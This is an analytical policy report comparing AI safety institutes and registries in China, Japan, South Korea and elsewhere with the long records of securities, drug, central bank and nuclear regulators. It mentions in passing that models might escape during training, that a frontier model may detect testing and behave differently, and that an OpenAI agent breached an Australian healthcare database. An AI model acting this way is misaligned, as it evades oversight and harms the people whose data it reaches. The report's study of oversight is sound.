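The essay would be easier to abandon than the planning agency's statement, because the journal could just stop covering the subject. The agency would find its promise slightly harder to drop, since it has promised the law twice and companies and other ministries may prepare for it, but it gave no date or draft that anyone could hold it to. Xi's demand in July that AI should "always remain under human control" may bind officials more than either statement, because they cannot easily contradict him, but the phrase is broad enough to fit almost any policy.

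A statute would constrain the Chinese government less than it would constrain a Western government, because the Communist Party controls the courts and faces no competitive elections. The registration system would be harder to give up than anything announced in November, because the Party has relied on it for three years to control what hundreds of chatbots write. The commitment is therefore durable, but it covers only the subjects in the question bank.

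### Turning the registry to severe risks

The CAC could change the question bank, which is the best argument against reading too much into it. China already has the law, office and procedure that most governments would need to create before they could block a dangerous model. The CAC finalised its measures only about three months after publishing the draft in April 2023. Companies must update their test questions at least monthly and their keyword lists weekly, so they are used to new demands. China's national computer emergency response centre, which knows about cyberattacks, helped draft the standard, and the Association's members could supply experts on other risks. If the leadership came to believe the warning in *Qiushi*, the CAC could add a section on weapons and cyberattacks and hold up any model that failed it.

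The government does have the power to refuse registration. An instruction from Xi's commission could stop one within days, and no company would sue. Building a test good enough to base such refusals on would take longer. A list of questions can show whether a chatbot refuses an obvious request for a pathogen's recipe, but finding out whether the underlying model could guide a determined novice requires biologists, weeks of work and access to a version without safeguards. Applicants currently do most of the testing themselves, and a company that fails its own test can adjust the model and run the test again.

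The registry would also not cover the risks that *Qiushi* described unless the measures changed too. A model could escape during training or internal use, before anyone applies to register it, and a developer may be able to publish a model's weights without ever applying. Extending the rules to development would put the CAC in conflict with the ministries that want China to catch up with American laboratories, a harder fight than the one over the 2023 draft.

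The CAC could show that its approach had changed by restoring the 2024 passage on weapons and self-copying AI, this time with test questions and a pass mark close to 100 per cent. Publicly holding back a model from a leading company, such as Alibaba or DeepSeek, because it failed such a test would be a stronger sign.

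## Japan, South Korea and the smaller institutes

China's internet regulator can hold back a chatbot because its developer needs Chinese users. Japan and South Korea have much less leverage over OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, which build and launch their frontier models abroad. Both countries still opened an AI safety institute in 2024 and have since brought a national AI law into force. Neither institute is publicly recorded as having changed a release, so both rate a 0 on the scale of recorded influence. Their budgets, staff and laws still show how much each government will do for safety when it has little say over deployment.

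| | Japan | South Korea |
|---|---|---|
| Opened | February 2024 | November 2024 |
| Host | Information-technology Promotion Agency (IPA) | Electronics and Telecommunications Research Institute (ETRI) |
| Head | Akiko Murakami, also an executive at the insurer Sompo | Kim Myung-joo |
| Staff | 31 in April 2026, including people with shared posts | 7 in the evaluation office in September 2026, 6 of them technical |
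| Money | ¥8.8 billion from a supplementary budget (about $59 million) | 8.9 billion won for 2026 (about $6.6 million) |
| Law | AI promotion law, with no penalties | AI Basic Act, with fines of up to 30 million won (about $22,000) |

### Japan's promise of 200 staff

In *AISI機能強化の方向性（案）* (2026), an April paper on strengthening Japan's AI Safety Institute, Cabinet Office (内閣府) officials concluded that the institute could not build its own evaluation tools or evaluate models because it lacked staff and money. It had instead written guides for companies, for example on how to search an AI system for weaknesses. Partners did much of the technical work that appeared under the institute's name. The National Institute of Informatics prepared a dataset for making Japanese answers safer, and contractors including NEC built a tool that checks for harmful output. Nobody at the institute was looking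 for backdoors or deliberate manipulation in models. Governments seldom publish such criticism of their own safety institutes, although these officials wanted to enlarge theirs and so had a reason to dwell on its weaknesses.

The institute is also slow, because so many bodies have a say in it. The economy ministry and the Digital Agency oversee its host, and 12 ministries and agencies and five research organisations take part in its work, according to the Japan AI Safety Institute's overview (2026). A council of senior officials under the Cabinet Office sets policy, while a lower-ranking committee chaired by Murakami decides on projects. In the institute's *National Status Report on AI Safety in Japan 2025* (2026), staff described a "virtual organization" whose partners follow different rules on handling information and whose layers of governance make it hard to respond quickly. They also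 complained that limits on civil service pay made hiring harder.

In December 2025 Prime Minister Sanae Takaichi told two ministers to gather people from every ministry, universities and industry and to aim for 200 staff at Japan's AI safety institute, the size of the British one. The government's new AI plan promised to double the existing staff of about 30 "immediately", as Asia News Network's *Japanese government plans to double staff tasked with checking AI safety* had reported from a draft. The April paper was less ambitious, planning for 60 staff in fiscal 2026, which ends in March 2027, and 100 by fiscal 2028, with no date for reaching 200.

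The government's ¥8.8 billion is 23 times the ¥380 million the institute received from the previous year's supplementary budget, and almost six times the American centre's annual appropriation. But it came from a supplementary budget, which is a single payment. The ruling Liberal Democratic Party had asked for steady yearly grants and for the Cabinet Office to share responsibility for the institute, which would require a change in the law. In April officials were still considering both requests.

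Much of the money also seems to be meant for private contractors. The economy ministry's plan for one of the projects, *AIセーフティ・インスティテュート（AISI）の抜本的機能強化の推進* (経済産業省, 2026), shows the funds passing from the Cabinet Office to the ministry, then to the IPA, and then to contractors. By March 2027 the project is to produce a guide on AI agents, a tool for testing them, three datasets and an evaluation program. These would be useful, but they don't include a team that can find out whether an unreleased model is dangerous.

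Staffing at Japan's institute has lagged behind funding. From February, officials asked ministries to lend 13 people for one or two years, to arrive between April and July. Five would write industry guidelines and help design certification, and only three would work on security. If all 13 arrived and nobody left, the institute would have 44 staff, 16 short of its target of 60. In late September, a South Korean lawmaker published figures that still gave Japan 31 staff and a target of 60 for the year. Those figures may repeat the April paper, so the institute could have grown since then, but no later count shows that it has.

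The spending is a sunk cost, which makes it better evidence of commitment than Takaichi's target. It is still small beside what Japan spends on developing and using AI. 内閣府's *令和8年度ＡＩ関連予算について* puts the government's AI budget for fiscal 2026 at ¥502.7 billion, including ¥387.3 billion for a Japanese foundation model for robots and other physical systems. The institute's supplementary money equals less than 2 per cent of that budget. The institute's proposed purpose also leans towards industry, since the April paper proposed that it help make Japan the easiest country in the world in which to develop and use AI.

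Japan's AI promotion law, fully in force since September 2025, has the same aim. It asks businesses to cooperate with government policy, and lets the government investigate harmful uses of AI and give guidance. The institute is to provide technical help with investigations into matters such as deepfakes, copyright infringement or discriminatory hiring. Companies face no penalty for ignoring the guidance, and the law does not let ministers demand a test or delay a launch. Japan chose to make the law this weak, since it was able to write strong regulatory powers into law for nuclear power after the Fukushima accident.

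### South Korea's six evaluators

The South Korean institute has even fewer people to test models. *AI 위험 검증 강화하는 주요국…韓 안전 평가 인력 6명뿐* (김, 2026), published in September, reported figures that Lee Jeong-heon, a lawmaker from the governing Democratic Party, obtained from the science ministry and the institute. The evaluation office had seven staff, one of whom handled legal questions. The other six tested models by running them to see whether they would help with hacking or biological weapons and whether users could get past their safeguards. They had five GPU servers, the specialised computers that run large models, two of them rented from a commercial cloud company. Lee's office said this was not enough to test the largest models properly.

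By the same figures, the British institute has about 14 times the money and more than 16 times the technical staff of the Korean one. The Korean budget is closer to that of the American centre, at about two thirds of its $10 million appropriation. Lee's figures also put the American centre at 34 staff, with a plan to reach 80. That fits an estimate of 29 to 43 people based on the centre's budget, but the Japanese institute's report, published in March, put the number at about 60. Governments evidently use outdated or inconsistent figures when comparing themselves with one another.

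Lee wants the institute to control its own budget and hiring, which it cannot do as part of ETRI. The AI Basic Act already gives the institute a legal basis, which the American and British bodies lack, but it merely allows the science minister to run such an institute and does not make it independent.

### The AI Basic Act

South Korea's AI Basic Act took effect on 22 January 2026. A developer whose model took at least 10²⁶ arithmetic operations to train must assess and reduce the model's risks throughout its life, maintain a system for monitoring and responding to safety incidents, and report the results to the Ministry of Science and ICT. The threshold is ten times the European Union's. As of June, no model met it, according to 박 (2026), in *오픈AI, 보안 이어 '안전' 韓과 협력 강화…AI안전연구소와 MOU*. The ministry may not be able to tell whether a model meets it, since developers rarely publish how much computing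 they used, and 박 pointed out that checking requires their cooperation.

The ministry enforces the Act. It can investigate a company and order it to stop or correct a violation, and a company that ignores the order faces a fine of up to 30 million won. The same maximum applies to companies that fail to tell users they are dealing with generative AI or fail to appoint a required local representative. The ministry also promised to wait at least a year before imposing any fines. The fixed limit on fines under the European AI Act, €15 million, is several hundred times higher. A large developer would hardly notice the Korean fine, but it might still obey an order to avoid bad publicity and trouble with other Korean regulators.

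The Act is a weak signal of commitment because it binds South Korea to little that it might later regret. The fines are small and delayed, the duties on large models may not yet apply to any model, and developers do not need the ministry's approval before a release. The Act is still a firmer basis than Japan's law, since it contains duties and a power to issue orders that parliament could strengthen without starting again.

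A conflict of interest is likely to test the Act soon, because the ministry that enforces it also wants South Korea to build its own frontier model. Nam (2026), in *Korea to launch $3.5 bil. frontier AI project next year*, reported that the government would invest 4.7 trillion won in the project as equity, of which 3.9 trillion won would buy 10,000 of Nvidia's Vera Rubin chips. If each chip sustained 3 × 10¹⁵ operations a second, training on all of them would reach the Act's threshold in about 39 days. The first Korean model that the Act covers could therefore be partly owned by the state, and six evaluators with five servers would have to test it.

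The ministry's priorities are the same in the rest of the budget. It plans to spend more than 6 trillion won on AI performance and infrastructure in 2027 and less than 30 billion won on safety and trust, a ratio of 224 to 1 according to *AI 침해·해킹 지속되는데…안전 예산, 성능·인프라와 224배 격차* (박, 2026). Chips are far more expensive than evaluators, so the two sums should not be equal. But the government could make safety tests a condition of its investment, which would give the institute its first real influence over a release at almost no extra cost.

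### Agreements without early access

South Korea concluded two agreements with American developers in June 2026. On 17 June, OpenAI and the institute agreed to exchange evaluation methods and benchmarks and to develop tests suited to the Korean language and society. The science ministry announced the other agreement, with Anthropic, on 18 June. It goes further because the institute and Anthropic plan to evaluate models and AI agents together, according to 김 (2026), in *정부, 앤트로픽과 'AI 안전' 협력 체결…글로벌 AI 동맹 확대*. Neither agreement, as reported, promises access to a model before its release. When the ministry announced the Anthropic agreement, the company's two strongest models had been unavailable to everyone for six days because of the American export order.

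Japan's October 2025 agreement with Anthropic is similar. It covers sharing information on evaluations, developing tools and benchmarks, and discussing trends. Japan's ruling party wanted developers from around the world to have their frontier models tested at the institute before launch, but the plan in the April paper was to build the test environment first and carry out evaluations later. Britain's institute tested Anthropic's Mythos the same month.

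Singapore's experience suggests that good relations with a company do not bring early access to its models. Anthropic signed an agreement with Singapore's digital ministry in October 2026. By then GIC, the country's sovereign wealth fund, had led a $30 billion investment round in the company, and more than 1,500 officers at the government's technology agency were using its coding tool. But Michael Sellitto, Anthropic's head of policy for the region, said that Singapore did not get priority access to unreleased models (Koh, 2026, *Anthropic to work with Singapore to evaluate AI models for safety*). Singaporean organisations could apply to the company's cyber verification programme like anyone else.

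The Korean institute tests recent Korean and foreign models for cyber, national security and agent risks, according to 정 (2026), in *[AI 세이프가드] ③ AI도 '스트레스 테스트' 한다……한국의 'AI 안전 시험장' 가보니*, which reports on a visit there. Anyone can test a model that is already on sale, and the results come too late to affect its launch, though they could still lead to a fix. Safeguards may work less well in Korean or Japanese than in English, and a local institute is well placed to notice. This testing would rate a 1 if a company credited the institute with a particular change, but neither Japan nor South Korea has published such a case.

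The American government may also have to agree to early access, as it apparently did before Britain's institute resumed its tests in October. In August Ha Jung-woo, vice chairman of South Korea's presidential AI council, warned that export controls on the best models could return at any time, according to Nam's *New AI policy chief warns of export control risks* (2026). He wanted to keep building Korean models. Nam's *Ban on foreign access to Anthropic models highlights need for AI sovereignty* (2026) shows that others had reached the same conclusion in June. Japan instead responded to Mythos with a draft revision of its AI plan that proposed closer cooperation with foreign agencies and developers, according to Japan Herald's *Japan to enhance global cooperation on AI risks*.

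### What a country without a frontier developer can decide

A government cannot stop a foreign company from building a model or launching it elsewhere. If it blocks the model at home, its businesses lose a useful tool and the company loses a small market. So the modest size of these institutes may reflect a sensible judgement about what testing could achieve rather than indifference to the danger.

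South Korea has nevertheless shown that a country can affect a foreign release within its borders. In February 2025 its data protection commission persuaded the Chinese developer DeepSeek to suspend new downloads of its chatbot app. Downloads resumed about ten weeks later, after DeepSeek had changed how it handled users' data. Existing users could keep using the app during the suspension, so this rates a 2. The commission was concerned about privacy, not dangerous capabilities, but unlike the institute, it had a law that already applied to DeepSeek and gave the company reason to expect trouble if it refused.

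Countries without a frontier developer also have to deal with the consequences of models they did not build. In September 2026 Prime Minister Anthony Albanese revealed that an OpenAI agent had breached an Australian healthcare database in June, Koh reported, and OpenAI later appeared before an Australian inquiry. Governments need to learn about such incidents quickly and have people who can understand them. Both are possible without a frontier developer, but small institutes provide at most the expertise.

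### Five smaller institutes

| Country | Founded | Money | Host | Who does the work | Legal powers | Recorded influence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Singapore | 2024 | No separate budget; S$50 million for its host from 2022 | Digital Trust Centre, Nanyang Technological University | University researchers | None | 0 |
| Canada | 2024 | C$50 million over five years, or C$10 million a year | Federal innovation department | A small office, with research through national science bodies | None | 0 |
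| India | 2025 | ₹205 million over five years for a wider programme on trusted AI | IndiaAI Mission, under the electronics and IT ministry | Partner universities and institutes | None | 0 |
| France | 2025 | No budget of its own | Prime minister's defence and security secretariat, with the economy ministry | Staff of four existing public bodies | None | 0 |
| Australia | Announced 2025, opened 2026 | A$29.9 million at its launch | Federal industry department | Its own new staff | None | 0 |

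Headcounts would be a poor measure of most of these institutes, because they borrow researchers who keep their main jobs elsewhere. The budgets are hard to compare for the same reason. Canada's is the clearest, at C$10 million a year, which is close to South Korea's. France's institute brings together its cybersecurity agency, a computer science institute, the national metrology laboratory and a unit that examines online platforms, so it may draw on more expertise than its missing budget suggests.

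France's institute also has the best reporting line of the five, to a secretariat that works for the prime minister, but this does not help it influence releases because the European Commission alone enforces the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models. Australia's institute faces fewer such obstacles but has little money. In *Supercharging our AI Safety Institute now could make all the difference* (QOSHE, 2026), a reposted opinion piece, an Australian MP asked for up to A$100 million a year, more than three times the whole launch commitment. The MP argued partly that Australia had a chance to lead a growing industry, which may appeal to a treasury more than safety does.

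### The international network

The international network of institutes has ten members: Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. The United States initiated its first meeting, in November 2024, and the United Kingdom now coordinates it. At a meeting in San Diego in December 2025, the members renamed it the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, dropping the word "safety" from its name as the American centre had done six months earlier.

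The network's supporters can point to practical work. Members have run joint testing exercises, including one on how to evaluate language models in different languages, and Japan has led the joint testing track. In February 2026 the members published a paper on where they agreed and disagreed about AI evaluation. They agreed, for example, that an evaluation needs a clear purpose. An institute of 30 people benefits from borrowing the methods of a body of 200, and a shared method could eventually become one that developers adopt everywhere. The Japanese government also hopes to use the network to learn about foreign incidents that official channels miss.

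Membership in the network has not brought countries access to unreleased models, which is the least it should bring if it gave them influence over releases. When Anthropic announced Mythos in April 2026, it gave the model to the British institute but to no European Union body, although both belonged to the network. Japan, South Korea and Singapore have been members from the start, and none of their agreements with Anthropic commits the company to early access. Britain's access comes from its own staff, money and relations with the companies. Only the British and American bodies took part in the most informative joint test of 2026, which was of the Chinese model Kimi K3.

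Membership in the network is poor evidence that a country has an institute. Australia attended the first meeting as a member a year before its government announced an institute. India has an institute and hosted the network's fifth meeting, but is not a member. A government can join without spending much, changing a law or promising to act on test results. Paying for joint work is better evidence that a government takes AI safety seriously. In July 2025 the British and Canadian institutes announced the Alignment Project, a fund for research on keeping AI systems under human control, worth about ¥3 billion ($20 million) by the Japanese Cabinet Office's conversion.

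The network could give smaller countries some influence if members with early access shared their findings before a launch. A Korean tester who knew that British colleagues had broken a safeguard in English could test it in Korean while the company still had time to fix it. The developer, and probably the American government, would have to agree.

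## Drug, securities, banking and nuclear regulators with long records

The oldest AI safety institutes date from November 2023, so nobody can yet compare their budgets, staff or legal powers with long-term results. Researchers have made such comparisons for securities regulators, medicines agencies and central banks, in one case over 40 years of data. Japan rebuilt its nuclear regulator after a disaster, which lets us compare the same industry under two regulatory designs. These bodies face somewhat different problems from an AI body, but they provide the best long-run evidence on whether a regulator's funding, legal powers or reporting line is associated with its effect on the companies it oversees.

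### Securities regulators: staff and budgets against powers on paper

In 2006 the economists Rafael La Porta, Florencio Lopez-de-Silanes and Andrei Shleifer compared investor protection across countries and concluded that public regulators did little for the growth of stock markets, a point the World Bank repeated in its policy advice. The economists had scored each regulator on formal features, such as independence from the executive, power to investigate and the criminal penalties available. In *Public and Private Enforcement of Securities Laws*, Jackson and Roe (2009) suspected that these scores measured the wrong thing, and asked whether a regulator's staff and budget would be better predictors.

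They measured staff per million inhabitants and budget per billion dollars of GDP, and compared these figures with four features of each stock market: total value, trading volume, number of domestic companies and number of new listings. Their main sample had staff figures for 38 countries and budgets for 34. They repeated the tests on a smaller, cleaner sample and on a larger one that included estimates.

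In the first set of tests, the staff or budget figure was statistically significant in 14 of the 16 places where Jackson and Roe used it, while the index of formal powers was significant in 3 of 12. The association was also large. A budget one standard deviation higher (about $109,000 more per billion dollars of GDP) was associated with a stock market larger by roughly 79 percentage points of GDP. The average market was worth about 80 per cent of GDP, so this would nearly double it.

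A regulator's formal powers and resources can diverge. France's securities regulator scored 0.77 on the index of formal powers, well above average, but its budget was under $29,000 per billion dollars of GDP, about a third of the average. The Dutch regulator had slightly below-average powers and well above-average resources. The scoring of powers was also a problem, because the two best-known indices had a correlation of −0.11, so a regulator that scored high on one was no more likely to score high on the other.

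The finding is weaker than it first appears. Hong Kong, Luxembourg and Singapore have very large markets and regulators for their size, and they pull the results upwards. When Jackson and Roe reduced the weight of extreme cases, staff and budgets stayed significant in 71 per cent of the tests with one technique and in 50 per cent with a stricter one. Resources did not predict how efficient or stable a market was, or how widely investors held its shares. The study also cannot show that spending on regulators causes markets to grow. A country with a large stock market has many shareholders who want protection, and their demands may have led to the larger budget. Jackson and Roe think the influence runs both ways.

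*Public Enforcement of Securities Laws Is Effective* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2024) reports that later work mostly supports Jackson and Roe over the 2006 conclusion. But staff and money measure only what a regulator could do. Jackson and Roe note that the United States and Britain spent similar amounts on securities regulation, but American regulators imposed far more public penalties.

If the result holds for AI, a well-funded body with few powers should achieve more than a thinly staffed one with many. Britain's institute and the EU's AI Office, which has 38 people on its safety team, fit that pattern so far, though the Office has had its powers for only four months. The AI budgets are also small. Britain's economy produces about £3 trillion a year, so the institute's £66 million comes to about £22,000 per billion of GDP, less than the French securities regulator had. The American centre's $10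 million comes to little more than $300 per billion. Dividing by GDP is somewhat unfair to large countries, because testing a frontier model costs about the same in any country, whereas a securities regulator's work grows with its market, so the absolute sum is probably the better measure for AI bodies.

Settled law carries over least to AI. An extra inspector at a securities regulator can look for known offences, such as insider trading or false accounts, at hundreds of domestic companies that must answer questions. Extra testers at an AI institute have no such law to rely on, so they may produce more findings without more changes.

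### Medicines: more reviewers and faster approvals

A company cannot sell a new drug in the United States until the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approves it. Most AI bodies lack this kind of power. In the 1980s companies and patients complained that approval took too long. Congress responded with the Prescription Drug User Fee Act of 1992, which let the agency charge companies for reviews and spend the money on staff, in return for meeting deadlines. Critics said the industry was now buying hasty approvals.

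Carpenter, Chernew and Smith (2003) tested whether the source of the money affected review times, or just the number of people it paid for. They compared the review times of 843 applications submitted between 1977 and 2000 with the agency's staffing and the companies' characteristics. Review times fell by 3.3 months for every 100 additional staff. The amount of funding seemed to matter much more than its source.

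Other researchers disagree about the fees. *Factors influencing FDA drug approval decisions beyond clinical trial evidence* (Forrest, Lodge and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 15 studies of the agency, including a 2004 paper by Mary Olson. Olson found that user fees cut the average review time by 34 per cent even after allowing for changes in staff and workload, which suggests that the fees also changed how the agency behaved. If so, an agency's dependence on company money may matter even when the money is well spent. The two findings are hard to reconcile fully because staffing, fees and deadlines all changed within a few years of one another.

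Faster approval is not necessarily safer, and the research offers much less evidence about safety than about speed. Ten of the 15 studies that Forrest and colleagues found used speed as a main outcome, rather than whether the agency made the right decision. The studies' most consistent finding was that the FDA usually follows its committees of outside advisers. One of the well-known exceptions came in 2021, when it approved the Alzheimer's drug aducanumab against its committee's recommendation. A congressional inquiry later criticised how closely the agency had worked with the manufacturer.

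According to CTV News' *FDA deadlines may impact drug safety*, a 2008 Harvard study found that drugs the FDA approved right on its deadline were more likely to cause safety problems later than those it approved with time to spare. The FDA disputed this with its own statistics. Difficult applications may also be more likely to run up against a deadline, in which case the drug rather than the rush would explain some of the later trouble. *Assessing Impacts of PDUFA on FDA Drug Approval Times*, an economic study of the FDA's user fees, observes that there is little evidence on whether the agency is too slow or too fast, partly because the costs and benefits of speed are hard to measure.

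The 2025 layoffs may provide another test. *Innovative strategies for early detection of cardiotoxicity*, a medical paper, reports that the agency cut about 3,500 posts that April, more than one in six, and predicts slower reviews and weaker safety monitoring as a result. If the 2003 estimate also applies to staff cuts, losing 200 of the staff who matter for reviews would add over six months to an application.

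How far the drug studies apply to AI depends on whether a product can launch before testing ends. A drug stays off the market until the FDA finishes its review, so extra staff bring the launch forward and companies have a reason to pay for them. The same logic would apply to AI under the MONITOR Act's approval rule. Under voluntary testing, the developer picks the launch date and an understaffed institute runs out of time, so extra staff would allow more thorough tests without changing the date. The Harvard result is also a reason for caution about the 30-day window in the American framework, because a small team would often have to decide in the last few days whether a doubtful result mattered.

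The FDA's biggest advantage over AI evaluators is its mature testing methods. Companies run controlled trials to agreed methods, and reviewers can compare patients who took the drug with similar patients who did not. A frontier model may also recognise that it is being tested and behave differently, which a drug cannot do. A hundred more AI evaluators would therefore probably add less certainty than a hundred more drug reviewers, at least until AI testing methods improve.

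### Central banks: the statute and the governor's job

Governments are often tempted to print money or hold down interest rates before an election, which brings growth now and inflation later. An independent central bank is supposed to remove that temptation. A minister deciding whether a profitable but risky AI model can go on sale faces a similar conflict between early benefits and later harm, so the evidence on central banks is relevant to whether AI bodies should be independent of ministers.

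Cukierman, Webb and Neyapti (1992), in *Measuring the Independence of Central Banks and Its Effect on Policy Outcomes*, examined whether countries with more independent central banks had lower inflation. They covered up to 72 countries, 21 industrial and 51 developing, between 1950 and 1989. They measured legal independence by scoring 16 provisions of each bank's charter from 0 to 1, including the governor's term and dismissal, who has the final say on monetary policy, whether the charter puts stable prices first, and how much the bank may lend to the government.

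They knew that practice could differ from the law, so they also measured how often the governor changed. A country that replaced its governor every four years had a turnover rate of 0.25 a year. They reasoned that a governor who expects to leave before the government does will find it hard to resist the government, so a rate above 0.2 or 0.25 should be a bad sign. For 23 countries, they also surveyed specialists about how the bank worked in practice.

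A central bank's legal independence alone was a surprisingly poor guide to which countries had a problem. The median score for legal independence was 0.33 in industrial countries and 0.34 in developing ones. Argentina's central bank charter scored 0.40 for the 1980s, higher than those of France, Britain or Japan. It gave the governor a four-year term, but by tradition the governor offered to resign whenever the government or the finance minister changed. The average Argentine governor lasted about 13 months, and the country had some of the highest inflation in the sample.

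| | Industrial countries | Developing countries |
|---|---|---|
| Legal independence | More independence went with lower inflation | No relation |
| Turnover of governors | No clear relation; no country had a rate above 0.20 | Higher turnover went with higher inflation |

Cukierman and colleagues measured inflation by the share of its value that money loses in a year, so that a few cases of extreme inflation would not dominate the results. This share is D = π/(1 + π), where π is the inflation rate, so 100 per cent inflation gives a D of 0.5. In industrial countries, a rise in the legal score from Japan's 0.18 to Germany's 0.69 went with a fall in D of about 0.03, or about three percentage points of annual inflation when inflation is low. In developing countries, D was 0.28 higher for each additional change of governor per year. By that relationship, if a developing country with 10 per cent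 inflation and a new governor every five years began replacing its governor every year, D would rise by 0.22, from 0.09 to about 0.31, which is equivalent to inflation of about 46 per cent.

The association between central bank governors' turnover and inflation runs partly the other way, because a government may blame and dismiss the governor when prices rise. Cukierman and colleagues compared each decade with the one before and found that high turnover predicted later inflation and high inflation predicted later turnover. Low turnover is also an ambiguous sign of independence, since a governor can keep the job for years by doing as the government wishes. In industrial countries, the link between legal provisions and low inflation came entirely from tight limits on lending to the government, and the rules on appointments, policy and objectives added nothing significant.

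Later studies partly support this. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Central Bank Independence and Economic Performance*, inflation in industrial countries was lower and steadier where central banks scored higher on indices of whether they could refuse to finance deficits and put stable prices first. Cukierman, Miller and Neyapti's *Central Bank Reform, Liberalization and Inflation in Transition Economies* (2001) covers 26 former socialist economies, many of which passed laws in the 1990s making their central banks very independent. Legal independence was unrelated to inflation early in their reforms, but was associated with lower inflation once they had freed much of the economy from state control. Garriga (2016) built a much larger dataset of 182 countries and found that the link between legal independence and inflation depends heavily on which countries are in the sample.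 Jeroen Klomp and Jakob de Haan combined 59 studies in 2010 and concluded that journals had favoured positive findings, but that a real effect remained after allowing for this.

This predicts that a statute will protect an AI testing body or regulator mainly in countries where governments already obey inconvenient laws. It also suggests that specific prohibitions work better than general declarations of independence. A rule barring ministers from suppressing test results, for example, would be similar to the limits on lending. Where governments don't reliably obey such laws, outsiders should watch how long the head of the body stays. The American testing centre had three heads between April and July 2026, a turnover rate far above the danger line for central banks, although a few months is too short a period for a reliable average. Heads of AI bodies may also leave for better-paid jobs in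 industry rather than because of political pressure.

Central banks have one clear, measurable goal, and they act directly on the economy by setting interest rates. AI safety has no agreed measure comparable to inflation. A good record may just mean that no one has yet misused a model on a large scale.

### Statutes and actual independence

Many countries later copied the central bank model for regulators of telecoms, energy, competition and medicines. Hanretty and Koop's *Shall the law set them free?* (2012) examined whether legal independence makes such regulators independent in practice, using the careers of 321 chief executives at 87 agencies in 17 western European countries.

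Their measure of practice combined the turnover rate with political vulnerability, the share of changes of government that were followed within six months by a change of the agency's chief executive. To measure legal independence, they used an index that Hanretty and Koop had built in *Measuring the Formal Independence of Regulatory Agencies* with data from 175 agencies worldwide. The index covers provisions such as the length of the head's term, the grounds for dismissal, the reports the agency owes to ministers and the source of its money. Instead of choosing the weights themselves, Hanretty and Koop used the data to estimate how well each provision separated independent statutes from dependent ones. Rules against holding other public offices separated them well, while rules on who controls the budget hardly helped.

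Hanretty and Koop found that giving regulators formal independence by statute modestly increases their independence in practice. An increase of one standard deviation in formal independence raised actual independence by about 0.2 on a scale where the standard deviation was 0.82. The same increase in the rule of law, roughly the difference between Spain and Britain, raised it by about 0.5. Regulators were also more independent where more parties could veto government decisions, because a divided government finds it harder to punish a regulator. The political importance of the policy area made no detectable difference.

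The Greek government replaced the entire board of its financial markets regulator after the 2004 election. The regulator's score for actual independence was about 2.25 points below that of its German counterpart, BaFin. Moving from the weakest statute in the sample to the strongest would raise actual independence by only an estimated one point. To overtake BaFin, Greece would need the third-strongest statute in the sample and a legal culture as law-abiding as Norway's.

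Gilardi and Maggetti (2010), in *The independence of regulatory authorities*, are more sceptical. They compared 16 regulators using fuller evidence on practice, such as how often staff moved to and from politics or industry, how often they met politicians, and who influenced their budgets. The relation between legal independence and independence in practice was weakly positive and not statistically significant. BaFin and the Swedish competition authority were more independent in practice than on paper, while the Dutch telecoms regulator and the Swedish financial regulator were less so. Gilardi and Maggetti conclude that formal independence is neither necessary nor sufficient for independence in practice. Older agencies tended to be more independent, as did those that worked closely with their counterparts in other European countries.

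The two studies' results conflict less than their conclusions do. Gilardi and Maggetti had only 16 regulators and estimated the relation between law and practice at 0.37, with a margin of error from about −0.5 to 1.3, so they could easily have missed a modest effect. Hanretty and Koop's raw data also show almost no correlation (0.03), and the effect appears only when they compare countries with a similar respect for law. A likely reason is that countries such as Germany write weak guarantees and honour them, while others write strong guarantees because investors would not otherwise trust the government.

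Neither study measures whether an independent regulator regulates well. Gilardi and Maggetti give the example of Britain's Financial Services Authority, which had more than 2,500 staff, strong powers and real independence from ministers, but failed to prevent the financial crisis of 2008 and was later broken up by the government. Critics blamed its "light-touch" approach to the banks, which independence from politicians could not correct. Gilardi and Maggetti suggest that agencies with more independence from politicians tend to have less from the industry.

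Hanretty and Koop's study counted a regulator as independent only if it stood outside the chain of command leading to elected politicians. The American centre, the British institute and the EU's AI Office would all fail that test. Writing such a body into law should bring some protection in Britain or most of the EU, but not much by itself where officials readily ignore the law. An institute that works by agreement might also lose its only means of getting companies to cooperate if the law took it out of ministers' control before giving it powers.

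### Japan's nuclear regulator before and after Fukushima

On 11 March 2011 an earthquake and tsunami cut off power at the Fukushima Daiichi plant, and three reactors melted down. The plant's safety regulator, the Nuclear and Industrial Safety Agency (NISA), belonged to the Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry, which also promoted nuclear power. Officials moved between the ministry's promotional and regulatory sides during their careers, so an inspector who angered the industry could later have to work with it.

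In 2007 a review team from the International Atomic Energy Agency judged Japan's nuclear regulator, NISA, effectively independent of the bodies promoting nuclear power, and suggested only that the law should make this clearer. That same year, NISA officials asked a utility to arrange friendly questions at a public meeting about its plant, as the utility revealed after the Fukushima accident. TEPCO, which owned the Fukushima Daiichi plant, calculated in 2008 that a tsunami could reach more than 15 metres there, but did not tell NISA until 7 March 2011, four days before the tsunami struck.

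In 2002, after TEPCO admitted falsifying inspection records, the ministry shut one Fukushima reactor for a year, but NISA left protection against the worst accidents largely to the companies' voluntary measures. An independent commission that Japan's parliament appointed concluded in July 2012 that the industry had captured its regulators, who knew less about the technology than the companies did. In September 2012 the government replaced NISA with the Nuclear Regulation Authority.

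| | NISA, 2001 to 2012 | Nuclear Regulation Authority, from 2012 |
|---|---|---|
| Reporting line | Inside the economy ministry | A separate commission attached to the environment ministry |
| Who decides | The economy minister, on NISA's advice | Five commissioners with five-year terms, whom the prime minister appoints with parliament's consent |
| Staff | About 800, many of whom dealt with gas, electricity and other industries; a separate technical body had about 400 | About 500 at first, then about 1,000 after it absorbed the technical body in 2014 |
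| Protection against severe accidents | Mostly voluntary | Compulsory |
| Existing reactors | No general duty to meet new standards | They must meet new standards before they restart |

Staffing changed less than the law and the reporting line did. Most of the Authority's first employees came from NISA, and the biggest increase in staff came from a merger with an existing body. Judging by headcount alone, we would have expected little difference between the two regulators in 2013. The law also barred staff in principle from returning to the ministries that promote nuclear power, though it allowed exceptions in the first five years.

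Regulation has been much stricter since then. Japan had 54 reactors before the accident, and all of them had shut down by May 2012. Two restarted that summer on a political decision, before the Authority existed, and stopped again in 2013. New safety standards took effect in July 2013, and companies then applied to run 27 reactors, two of them still under construction. By the end of 2025 the Authority had approved 18, of which 14 had restarted. It had refused one and was still reviewing the other eight. The companies decided to scrap 21 reactors, including the ten at the two Fukushima plants.

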